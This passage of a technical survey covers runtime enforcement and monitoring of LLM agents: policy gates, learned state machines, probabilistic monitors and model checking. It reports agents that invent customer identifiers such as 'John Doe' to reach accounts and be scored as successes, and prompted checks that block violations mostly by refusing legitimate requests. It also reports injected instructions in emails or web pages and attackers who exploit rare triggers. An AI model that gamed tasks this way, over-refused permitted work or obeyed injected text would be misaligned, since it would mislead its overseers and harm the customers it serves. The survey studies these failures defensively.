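| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier |
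|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The low rates of safe success are striking, but the verifier didn't cause them. They were as low or lower without it.

The verifier seemed to work well. On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, it stopped 94.1% of the calls that broke the policy. This figure counts each proposed call separately, so an agent rejected three times before its call goes through adds three successes. After three rejections, the verifier let a call through whatever it contained, but only 28 of 1,980 runs reached that point, so this can't explain the results either.

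Invented identifiers were much more common, appearing in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, the agent got access to an account, and the benchmark recorded a success. The verifier was unlikely to prevent such lookups because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer. This probably explains why almost every run contained a violation even though the verifier stopped 94% of forbidden calls.

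Sah and colleagues blame the low rate of safe success mainly on agents that can't find a permitted alternative after a rejection. Their data only partly support this explanation. Counting both safe and unsafe successes, 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only rejections and 7.7% of runs with both rejections and tool errors.

The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The three-part design used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Much of the extra computation goes to a planner and a language model that reviews each action, which a gate written in ordinary code doesn't need. The gated agent in *Concordat* cost 7% less than the standard one in the first Haiku run under pressure and 11% more with gpt-4.1. Agent-C made tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B.

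Model size doesn't fully explain why the results differ from Agent-C's. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues used, yet with Agent-C the share of retail tasks it completed without a violation rose from 11% to 42%. The simulated customers and the definitions of a violation also differed, so we can't compare the percentages directly. Agent-C's rules were different too, because they let the agent open an order only if the user it found owns that order. Looking up an invented customer would therefore rarely let the agent open the real customer's order. The three studies suggest that a gate with precise rules reduces task completion only slightly, and that a prompted verifier is a poor substitute for one.

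### Rules about amounts, counts and sources

Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. The gate would also have to accept identifiers supplied by the customer, or the agent could never look up a customer by email. Because this rule depends on data values, it would multiply the states of a finite-state machine, as the refund amounts would.

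In September 2026, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, presented a system called ContrAgent that keeps the data outside the machine. Before each call, ordinary code works out whether certain conditions are true, such as:

- the refund is at most $42
- the agent has made at most two transfers
- the account number matches one stored earlier

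The machine reads only these true-or-false answers, so it stays small however large the amounts and counts become. In one ContrAgent example, a refund must follow an approval and may not exceed $42. The agent gets the approval and then proposes a $50 refund. The order is correct but the condition on the amount is false, so ContrAgent blocks the call. But because the amounts and counts are kept outside the machine, a search of its states can't show in advance whether the agent will get stuck at a limit.

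The rules are contracts with assumptions and guarantees, like those for robots. Each contract also specifies whether ContrAgent should block a forbidden call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass it to a person. The model gets a message that explains the problem and, where possible, names the next step, such as checking the policy first. A blocked refund doesn't count towards any limit, because ContrAgent reverses its effect on the counters.

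ContrAgent also handles some duties that a halting gate can't enforce. If a rule requires a confirmation after each refund and the agent tries to finish without sending one, the system prompts the agent to send it. If the agent still doesn't, the system can't force it to, so it records the run as a violation.

Rules about sources can also stop attacks that hide instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues treat a recipient as untrusted if its name appears in a tool result but not in the user's request. This nearly reverses the rule that Sah and colleagues propose. A tool result is a good source for a customer number but a poor one for a payment's destination, so each rule must state which sources it accepts. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, blocking untrusted recipients that were also missing from a list of legitimate ones cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%,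 and the agent completed only one fewer ordinary task. The list came from the benchmark's answers, though, and a real shop would have to write its own. Across all the models tested, most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call.

The most direct comparison of enforcement methods comes from their test on seven customer-service domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

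| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model both prevented violations largely by refusing legitimate requests. This got worse as the procedures grew longer. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two conditions, but only 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent added nothing to the prompt, so the agent could attempt any action, and the gate blocked only those the rules forbade. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but it did not make the agent more capable, and completion fell to 68%.

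The 98% depends on how well the rules cover the procedures. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, the rules caught about 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught only 55% of 95 such runs. The researchers calculated that reading the log perfectly would barely improve the overall figure, and attribute the misses to procedures their rules didn't cover.

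## Learning a finite-state model from recorded runs

ContrAgent's rules missed violations of procedures that nobody had formalised. For many agents, nobody has written down the agent's own steps either. An agent that chooses each action as it runs has no workflow graph to extract, but its harness can log every run. Software can turn these logs into a state machine that summarises the agent's behaviour, then estimate how often a run goes wrong.

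### Merging runs into one machine

Reading the logs one by one reveals little, because agents rarely take the same path twice. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, 82% of a coding agent's 2,000 runs followed a path that no other run took.

The first step is to give each log entry an event name. The study names tool calls after the tool and other entries after the message's sender and type. Conversation turns are harder to name because an agent can phrase the same request in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the recorded sessions, draw up a shared list of activities, such as requesting a confirmation, and label each turn with an activity from the list.

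Suppose the refund agent's logs contain 100 runs of two kinds:

- look up, ask, approve, look up, pay (60 runs)
- look up, ask, reject (40 runs)

A program first arranges them in a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ. These runs share "look up, ask" and then split. The tree accepts only the recorded runs and their beginnings, so it would reject almost any new run. The program therefore merges all the points in the tree that the same event leads to, and adds up the counts:

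| Last event | Next event and number of times |
|---|---|
| None (start) | look up 100 |
| look up | ask 100, pay 60 |
| ask | approve 60, reject 40 |
| approve | look up 60 |
| pay or reject | none |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition frequencies. After "look up", for example, the agent asks in 100 of 160 cases, or 62.5%.

Merging lets the machine accept new runs but also loses information. The machine accepts "look up, pay", although no recorded run contains a payment without approval. Its state records only the last event, so it can't distinguish a lookup before the approval from one after it.

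Methods that keep more of the context need more data. One older method, k-Tails, merges two states only if the same sequences of k events can follow them. On airline customer-service runs, it produced a machine with 38 states for k = 1 and one with 732 for k = 2. The larger machine could follow only 77% of the events in new runs. Merging states by their last event produced an 18-state machine that could follow nearly all of those events.

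*Automata from Agent Traces* also deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes odd detours, but it could also remove a single unapproved payment in thousands of runs, which may be what the shop needs to find.

### Learning by asking questions

Logs record only what an agent did, so they don't show what it can't do. The prefix tree, the merged machine, and a one-state machine that accepts everything all fit the 100 refund runs. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can reliably identify an arbitrary finite-state machine from accepted examples alone, however many it receives. Methods designed for both accepted and rejected examples can produce very poor models from logs. On the coding runs, one such method produced a machine with 59,510 states, and another produced a machine with a single state.

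Active learning avoids this problem by using queries. The best-known method is Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, described in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025). The algorithm queries whether the system accepts a particular trace and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the answer must include a trace that either the machine or the system accepts and the other rejects.

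L\* puts two traces in the same state if the same continuations are acceptable after both. Under the refund rule, "verify" and "verify, verify" share a state because a payment needs an approval first after either one. "Verify, approve" belongs to a different state because a payment can follow immediately. L\* keeps a table of traces and continuations, builds a candidate machine when the table is consistent, and extends the table whenever it receives a counterexample. It always finds the smallest correct machine, and *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) notes that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of that machine, the alphabet and the longest counterexample.

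With a real system, testers can answer the first kind of question by running the trace. They cannot answer the second kind with certainty, so they approximate the answer by running many more tests, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains. A difference that appears only on a long, untested trace can therefore go unnoticed.

L\* suits a deterministic gate whose code the tester can't see. The tester sends the gate sequences of calls, resets it each time, and notes which calls it refuses. A language-model agent is much harder to learn this way. It may pay in one run and refuse in the next, so one test doesn't settle whether a trace is possible. The tester controls the agent's inputs but can't force it to choose a particular action. And because the agent's choices can depend on anything earlier in the conversation, L\* may never stop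 finding new differences and adding states.

### How much the learned machines rule out

*Automata from Agent Traces* builds finite-state machines from twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. It learns from 80% of each dataset and tests on the rest. The machines have 7 to 43 states, and each takes at most 110 milliseconds to build.

Little can be learned about agents from the machines' small size, because merging by last event always gives one state per event type plus a start state, and the researchers sorted the log entries into 6 to 42 event types. The theorem in the full *Automata from Agent Traces* paper proves only that the machines have this number of states, although an abstract of the paper calls them "provably minimal".

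The study's main measure is replay fitness, the average share of a run's events that the machine can follow. The learned machines score at least 0.997 on new runs, but a one-state machine that accepts everything scores 1. Even with a restrictive machine, a run with a serious problem can score highly. If the machine follows the first 49 events of a 50-event run and rejects the last, a forbidden payment, the run still scores 0.98.

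The study therefore also tests what the machines reject. They reject every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. This is an easy test, because shuffling a long run almost always puts two events side by side that never occurred together in the logs. Changing one event at a time is harder:

| Runs with one change | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring events swapped | 93% rejected | 95% rejected | 93% rejected |
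| One event replaced | 78% rejected | 79% rejected | 77% rejected |
| One event deleted | 77% rejected | 80% rejected | 61% rejected |

Deletion matters most for the refund rule, because an agent that skips an approval produces a run with one event missing. In these customer-service datasets, the machines accepted 20% to 39% of the shortened runs. Some of those runs are harmless, since deleting the last event only ends the run early. But the machines can't replace a check that an approval took place.

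*Automata from Agent Traces* argues that the harness shapes behaviour more than the language model does, because one machine built from the runs of four models has a fitness of 1.000 on each of them. That score is almost guaranteed, because the machine already contains each model's transitions. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Average fitness in that test was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The models behave similarly, but they take some steps that are missing from one another's machines.

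### Predicting which runs will fail

The machine's states can help predict failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* replays a run and records how often it visits each state, how long the messages there are and how many errors occur. It also measures how surprising each event is, as −log₂ of its estimated probability. A classifier turns these numbers into a risk score.

The study reports the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across nine datasets, this ranges from 0.70 to 0.94. It is 0.89 on the only dataset whose labels concern safety, while the other datasets' labels mostly record whether the agent completed its task. Fitness alone scores about 0.5, so knowing whether a run fits the machine is almost no help in predicting whether it will succeed.

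Most of this predictive power doesn't require a state machine. On the coding runs, a classifier that used only simple statistics about the sequence of events scored 0.793, while one that used the details recorded at each state scored 0.813. The second classifier also used message lengths and error rates, which may explain some of the difference.

The study also simulates a monitor that stops a run when the agent seems to be stuck in a loop. On the coding runs, it caught 95.5% of failures, on average after about a third of the run. But 84.3% of all runs failed, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped would have failed, so an alarm added almost no information. These figures imply that it would also have stopped about 84% of the successful runs. A much stricter threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

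### Calculating the probability of a violation

Transition frequencies turn a state machine into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that on each turn the refund agent has a 2% chance of making a forbidden payment, an 18% chance of finishing properly and an 80% chance of continuing. If x is the probability that the run ends in a violation, then

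x = 0.02 + 0.80x

because the agent either makes the payment now or continues and faces the same risk again. So x = 0.02/0.20 = 10%. The risk within the first five turns is 0.10 × (1 − 0.80⁵), or about 6.7%.

A probabilistic model checker does the same for larger chains. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that the probability of reaching an unsafe state can be found by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown for each state. Their approach requires a finite set of states, and the accuracy of the answer depends on whether those states include everything that affects what happens next.

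In the machine learned from the 100 refund runs, "pay" follows "look up" in 37.5% of cases. Every run starts with a lookup, so the machine predicts that 37.5% of runs will consist of a lookup and an immediate, unapproved payment. None of the logged runs did. The fix is to record, before counting transitions, whether each lookup has an unused approval. Lookups without one then always lead to "ask", and the rest always lead to "pay". Adding the approval after counting would not work, because the frequencies would already mix the two cases.

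### AgentGuard

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning a finite-state model while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions. The software counts the transitions, updates the model, and regularly passes it to the model checker Storm, whose results can trigger an alert or stop the agent. The paper's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs in programs. After forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time.

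AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices, such as running a test suite, from their random results, such as whether the tests pass. The checker can calculate the highest probability of success over all possible ways of choosing. This is the probability for an agent that always makes the best choice, though Koohestani treats it as a forecast of whether the real agent will fix the bug. A forecast for the real agent must also use how often it makes each choice (the 75% and 25%), which turns the model back into a Markov chain.

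The highest probability of a violation is a useful worst case for safety because it doesn't assume that the agent will keep behaving as it has before. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the study doesn't measure how early its warnings come or how many are false.

### ProbGuard's warnings

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ProbGuard*. ProbGuard describes each state of the agent by a few true-or-false facts and learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs. During a new run, it looks up the probability that an agent in the current state will stay safe, and raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold.

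In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state is defined by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. The example chain has 184 transitions from the state in which the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off. The stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of this is about 17%.

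Some possible transitions never appear in a small sample. For the household robot, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that is physically possible. If a state has four possible successors and 30 recorded visits, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. This is safer than assuming zero, but the 3% comes from the added count rather than from observed behaviour.

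Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. The driving software combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The table shows the average warning time in four of the scenarios, and how often ProbGuard raised false alarms in separate safe runs:

| Scenario | Alarm below 30% chance of staying safe | Below 50% | Below 70% |
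|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Failing to stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| First collision scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Second collision scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so it has no practical value. At the threshold that raised no false alarms, the warning time ranged from 15.84 to 0.01 seconds. ProbGuard's calculation took about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would arrive too late. The researchers also learned a separate model for each scenario, from 30 runs, so the results don't show how ProbGuard would perform in an unfamiliar traffic situation.

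The household robot did use a language model, GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard could respond to an alarm by stopping the robot or by adding a warning to the model's prompt:

| Response | Alarm below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the model | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the 90% threshold, stopping the robot prevented almost all unsafe runs, but more than half of the runs it stopped would probably have succeeded. Warning the model worked much better, because the robot could turn off the stove and carry on. Dantas and colleagues cite the resulting 65% fall in unsafe behaviour when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. They also note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

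ProbGuard can in principle guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its estimate is within ten percentage points of the true probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario or task. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error, not errors caused by states that leave out something important.

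ProbGuard depends heavily on well-chosen facts. *Automata from Agent Traces* tested ProbGuard's method on five sets of agent logs without handwritten facts, using the last event as the state. The method scored an average of 0.64 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, compared with 0.82 for the study's own classifier. This comparison is weak evidence of how well ProbGuard would work with states designed for the task.

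### Past behaviour is not permission

If the refund agent has always paid small refunds without approval, the learned machine contains that shortcut, and a gate built from the machine would permit it. The gate would also block a legitimate step that is missing from the logs, such as the first correction of a duplicate payment.

A developer could check the learned machine against the refund rule, using the same search as for a workflow graph. However, any violation the search finds may result from merging, like the payment straight after the first lookup. Replaying each log through the rule shows exactly whether that run broke it, so a search that finds no violation adds nothing about the recorded runs. The machine is more useful as a diagram for people to inspect. If they see an unexpected arrow, or a new one after an update, they can read the logs that produced it.

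### What clean runs can establish

*Automata from Agent Traces* calculates how many runs it takes to see every transition at least once. If there are r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough, except with probability δ. For the coding agent's 51 transitions, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 runs. The result doesn't cover rarer transitions. If one of them appeared in only one run in 10,000, the formula would require about 69,000 runs.

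The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from runs without violations. If a share p of runs contains a violation, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is approximately 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%. The shop needs about 3,000 clean runs to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If it handles 100,000 refunds a year, that could still mean up to 100 violations a year.

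The runs must be independent and resemble real use. Running the same ten test conversations 300 times each gives 3,000 runs but covers only ten situations. Developers can also wrongly assume independence when they combine the error rates of several safeguards. Suppose an identity check and a fraud filter each miss 5% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25% of bad requests, but if they fail on the same requests, both miss 5%. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold whatever the correlation.

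A new model version invalidates the bound, because the old runs came from a different agent, so the shop has to start counting again after each update. *Automata from Agent Traces* found that failure predictors trained on one model's runs scored 0.79 on average on another model, compared with 0.88 on the original. The worst pair scored 0.54.

The bound does not hold against an attacker, even if the agent stays the same. A message that causes a violation may be so rare among ordinary customers that it never appears in 3,000 runs, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. In the retail tests by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a gate broke the policy far more often with malicious customers than with ordinary ones.

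## How the number of states grows and what can reduce it

Tests can easily miss a violation that only one message in a million triggers. A model checker finds such a violation as easily as a common one because it visits every state of the model, however rarely the real agent reaches that state. But it needs enough time and memory to visit them all. Adding a fourth agent to the map-merging model from the agent contest was enough to fill 8 GB of memory.

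### Multiplying agents and data

Two agents with ten states each can be in up to 100 combined states, because each state of one can occur with each state of the other. Every further agent multiplies the number by ten, and an amount with 1,000 possible values multiplies it by 1,000:

| Model | Combined states, at most | Search time at a million states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
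| 5 agents and one amount | 100 million | under 2 minutes |
| 10 agents | 10 billion | under 3 hours |
| 12 agents | 1 trillion | nearly 12 days |
| 10 agents and one amount | 10 trillion | nearly 4 months |

These are upper limits. *Advances in Space and Time Efficient Model Checking of Finite State Systems* (Parashkevov, 2002) explains that a system of n components with m states each has between one reachable state, if the components deadlock immediately, and mⁿ, if they hardly interact. The refund agent and the employee, for example, reached only six of their sixteen combinations.

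Hoare's 1985 book famously overestimates the difficulty of checking a system for deadlock. In its example, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. A philosopher has six states and a fork has three, which gives at most 6⁵ × 3⁵, or about 1.9 million, combined states. Hoare concluded that no computer could ever check this system for deadlock, but Parashkevov's program did it in less than a minute. Parashkevov thinks Hoare overlooked that not all possible states are reachable, but checking even 1.9 million states would take only two seconds at the speed assumed above. Hoare's bigger mistake was to count traces instead of states, and he expected more than 2 to the power of 1.8 million traces.

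The number of states is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to check. Parashkevov found a model with 2¹²⁸ states much easier to check than a puzzle with 23,000. The checking program stores sets of states as logical formulas instead of lists, and a short formula can describe a huge set if the components don't affect one another. The puzzle was harder to check because its pieces constantly affect one another.

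None of these reductions makes it practical to model everything a language model reads. A context of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000 to the power of 100,000 possible values, or 10 to the power of 500,000. This number is finite, so a model checker would finish in theory, but in practice verifiers leave the context out of the model they check.

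### What grows linearly and what grows exponentially

The cost of a check depends on the size of the system and the size of the rule, in different ways:

| Type of check | Growth with the system's combined states | Growth with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| CSP refinement | linear | exponential in the rule's states, at worst |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | linear | exponential in the formula's length, at worst |
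| Computation tree logic (CTL) | linear | linear in the formula's length |

CTL is a temporal logic about branching futures. It can express, for example, that the agent can still complete a refund from every state it reaches, which neither LTL nor a refinement check can express in general. CTL takes little computation to check, but it can't replace LTL because each logic can express rules that the other can't.

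The work of checking grows linearly with the number of combined states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. The exponential growth with the size of the rule is often easier to avoid. Joining ten rules with four states each into one rule could produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Checking the rules one at a time gives the same answer, because a system obeys all ten together exactly when it obeys each of them.

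Laveaux, Groote and Willemse (2019) describe refinement checking as "PSPACE-hard" in *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking*, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. In refinement checking, the worst case comes from nondeterministic rules, because the checker must track every state the rule could be in.

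Laveaux and colleagues reduce this work with antichains. Suppose the search reaches the same agent state twice, once when the rule could be in state 1 or 2, and once when it could be in state 1, 2 or 3. The second case permits everything the first does. If the agent can't break the rule from the first, it can't break it from the second, so the checker skips the second. This doesn't help with the refund rule, because each event leads it to a single state.

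### What FDR has handled

The assumed speed of a million states a second is realistic for FDR. Gibson-Robinson and colleagues measured up to 7 billion states an hour, or about 1.9 million a second, on a server with 16 processor cores. Their largest check covered 19.8 billion states and 67 billion transitions in a little over seven hours. It needed almost 300 GB of storage, so FDR kept on disk what did not fit in the server's 128 GB of memory. Three other model checkers, Spin, DiVinE and LTSmin, ran out of memory on the same problem, although they were up to three times faster on smaller ones.

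Those results date from 2014. The University of Oxford's *FDR Manual* (2020) puts the limit at billions of states on one machine and trillions on a cluster, and reports that speed grew in proportion to the number of machines on a cluster of 64. If each machine handled 7 billion states an hour, that cluster would check a trillion in a little over two hours. Storing them at the 15 bytes per state of the largest 2014 check would take about 15 TB. According to Cocotec's *The FDR Command-Line Interface*, only checks of traces and failures get the full benefit of a cluster, because FDR can't yet spread the search for endless internal loops efficiently across machines.

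The latest version of FDR listed in Cocotec's *Release Notes* (2020) dates from May 2020 and only fixes a licensing fault, so FDR's capacity has probably changed little since then. Faster computers wouldn't help much, since a cluster with 64 times the power of one machine can handle fewer than two additional ten-state agents. Large models therefore need methods that avoid visiting most of the states.

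### Compressing components before combining them

Suppose each of ten refund agents has ten states, but seven of those states only record which step of an internal lookup the agent has reached. If the developer hides the lookup events, FDR may be able to replace each agent with an equivalent process of three states. The ten agents then have at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combined states instead of 10 billion.

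Replacing a process with a smaller one is sound only if the two are equivalent in the semantic model that the check uses. If they match only in their traces, for example, the check could miss a deadlock. The developer also must not hide an event that the rule mentions or that another process takes part in.

The manual calls compression FDR's most powerful way to reduce a model, but warns that it is hard to predict which kind will work best. It advises hiding as many events as possible, as early as possible. Compressing the finished system is pointless, because FDR would first have to visit all the states that compression is meant to avoid.

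Some systems stay small at every stage of assembly if each intermediate result is compressed. Roscoe, Gardiner and colleagues showed in *Hierarchical compression for model-checking CSP* how to check 10²⁰ dining philosophers for deadlock. Once the internal events are hidden, a long row of philosophers can be compressed to no more states than a short one. A checker can therefore join two compressed rows, compress the result and repeat. Starting with one philosopher, 67 doublings give a row of more than 10²⁰. Agents that each talk only to their neighbours might compress equally well, but a team in which everyone messages everyone else usually won't.

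### Ignoring the order of independent events

If ten agents each look up a different order, the lookups can happen in 3,628,800 sequences, which together pass through 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished lookups. All the sequences end in the same state. A checker that uses partial-order reduction can follow just one of them, which passes through 11 states.

*Partial-order reduction* (Steffen, 2021) gives two conditions for checking only one order of a set of events. The events must be independent, meaning that their order makes no difference, and they must be invisible to the property being checked. Lookups of separate orders normally meet both conditions. Two refunds of €60 from a shared budget of €100 aren't independent, because whichever comes first blocks the other. "Approve" and "pay" aren't invisible to the refund rule, which depends on their order. The checker must also not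 postpone an event forever. If one agent can repeat a lookup endlessly, a checker without this rule might keep following that loop and never examine another agent's forbidden payment.

FDR users can simply switch this reduction on, though it can't shrink every system that compression can. *Intel PMDK Transactions* (2023) used it to check software written for memory that keeps its contents when the power fails. The reduction made the main refinement checks feasible on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, but the results hold only up to fixed limits on the size of the model.

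### Treating identical agents alike

In a team of ten identical agents, it may not matter which agent is waiting for an approval, only how many are. The checker can then record just the number of agents in each state. If each agent has ten states, this reduces the number of combinations from 10 billion to 92,378.

Symmetry reduction requires that swapping any two agents leaves both the system's transitions and the rule being checked unchanged. Agents that use different language models can still meet this condition, because the formal model lets all of them choose any available tool. But an agent with an extra tool isn't interchangeable with the others. The map-merging agents weren't fully interchangeable either, because the leader with the lower number had priority.

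Gibson-Robinson and Lowe added symmetry reduction to FDR4. They report that it can now check systems that would otherwise have well over 10²⁶ states, more than 10¹⁶ times as many as the same computer could handle without the reduction. The improvement depends on how much symmetry a system has, so FDR4 can't necessarily check every system of that size.

### Replacing data with a few values or facts

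A harness might simply copy an order number from the customer's request to the payment service, without calculating with it. Such a program is data-independent, so checking it with a few values can cover infinitely many. Kundu, Lerner and Gupta (2007) explain in *Automated Refinement Checking of CSP Programs* that one value is enough if neither the program nor the rule compares two values.

The refund rule needs more than one order number in the formal model, because it compares the order that was approved with the order that was paid. With only one, the formal model could never show the agent using the kettle's approval to pay for the television. It needs enough order numbers to show every relevant pattern of equal and unequal values. The language model could react differently to different order numbers, but the formal model covers this if it allows the language model every choice for every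 number.

Amounts usually aren't data-independent, because programs add and compare them. Kundu and colleagues describe a program that should multiply its input by four but multiplies it by two instead. A check with the input 0 finds no error.

For amounts, a checker can start with a model that is too simple and add facts when it needs them, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The process might go like this:

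1. The initial model leaves out amounts, so it allows every payment after an approval, whether or not the amount is right.
2. The checker returns the counterexample "verify, approve, pay the wrong amount".
3. A program tests whether the harness's code can really produce this trace. If it can, the fault is real.
4. If the harness compares the amounts before it pays, the trace is impossible. The program adds the fact "the amounts match" to the model, and the checker searches again.

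Adding the new fact at most doubles the number of states, whereas storing both amounts, with 1,000 possible values each, would multiply it by a million. If the model passes the check in any round, the result also holds for the real harness, provided that each version of the model allows everything the harness can do. For software with infinitely many states, the rounds may never end, because each time a fact is added, the check can find another counterexample that the real software cannot produce.

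### Checking parts under assumptions about the rest

Suppose ten agents, each with ten states, work in two teams of five that interact only through a shared approval queue. The developer can write a four-state process that describes everything one team might do to the queue, then check the other team against it. Each check covers at most 400,000 states instead of 10 billion.

The result is sound only if each team keeps to its description, which must be checked separately. If each team's good behaviour depends on the other's, the argument can be circular. A circular argument is still sound for safety rules if each team keeps its promise until the other has broken its own, because then neither can be the first to break one. It fails for liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually, because two teams that each promise to answer after the other has answered can both keep their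 promises without either ever answering.

Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, replaced a whole protocol with a simpler one. The sliding window protocol can have several messages in transit at once, and it has too many states to check directly when its parameters are large. They matched its states with those of the smaller alternating bit protocol, then matched those with the states of a still simpler protocol that a model checker could search completely.

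Such a matching, called a simulation relation, must meet two conditions. Every starting state of the detailed system must match a starting state of the simple one. Whenever the detailed system takes a step, the simple one must be able to take zero or more steps to a state that matches the detailed system's new state. If the rule holds in every reachable state of the simple system, and matching states either both satisfy the rule or both break it, then the rule also holds in every reachable state of the detailed system.

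In an agent team, the detailed system might be a message service that loses and resends messages, and the simple one might be a service that delivers each message once. The method suits rules about which states can be reached. It can't show that a message will eventually arrive, because the simple system may stay in the same state while the detailed one resends forever.

### Checking a protocol for every number of agents

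A check with three agents doesn't rule out a fault that appears only with four. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can decide, for every protocol, whether it is safe for every number of agents.

No program can decide, for every agent design, whether rows of all lengths are safe, because a row of simple agents can imitate a computer. Each agent stores one symbol of the computer's memory, and neighbours pass messages to show which symbol the computer is working on. A row of n agents can carry out any computation that fits into n symbols. Suppose the agents make a forbidden payment exactly when the computation finishes. If it finishes, some row is long enough to reach the payment, and otherwise every row is safe. A program that could decide whether all rows are safe could therefore also decide whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible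 in 1936.

Restrictions on how the agents communicate can make the question answerable. Steven German and Prasad Sistla showed in 1992 that it is decidable for one controller and any number of identical, unnumbered agents that communicate in pairs. In such a system, adding an agent never removes a possible run, because the new agent can stay idle. The checker can then work with counts of agents, although the calculation can take an extremely large amount of computation. A harness with a pool of interchangeable refund agents could fit this pattern. The map-merging protocol doesn't, because its agents are numbered and compare those numbers.

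Sometimes a small system contains every fault that a larger one could have. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in 1995 that when identical agents pass a single token round a ring, and the token carries no data, checking rings of at most five agents is enough for several common kinds of rule. Lowe's hand proof also showed that checking a small system was enough, but only for the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol.

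CSP users can also try induction. They look for a process R such that a single agent refines R, and R combined with one more agent also refines R. The first check covers a team of one, and each use of the second extends the result by one agent. If both hold and R obeys the rule, so does a team of any size. These checks are finite, but no program can find a suitable R in every case, so a person may have to devise one.

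### Proof in place of search

A proof can cover infinitely many states without visiting any of them. One example concerns a harness that uses a counter n to enforce the refund policy with unlimited stored approvals. The harness adds one to n after each valid approval, pays only if n is greater than zero, and subtracts one after each payment. Let a be the number of valid approvals so far and p the number of payments. The proof shows that a − p = n and n ≥ 0 at all times:

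- At the start, all three numbers are zero.
- An approval adds one to both a − p and n.
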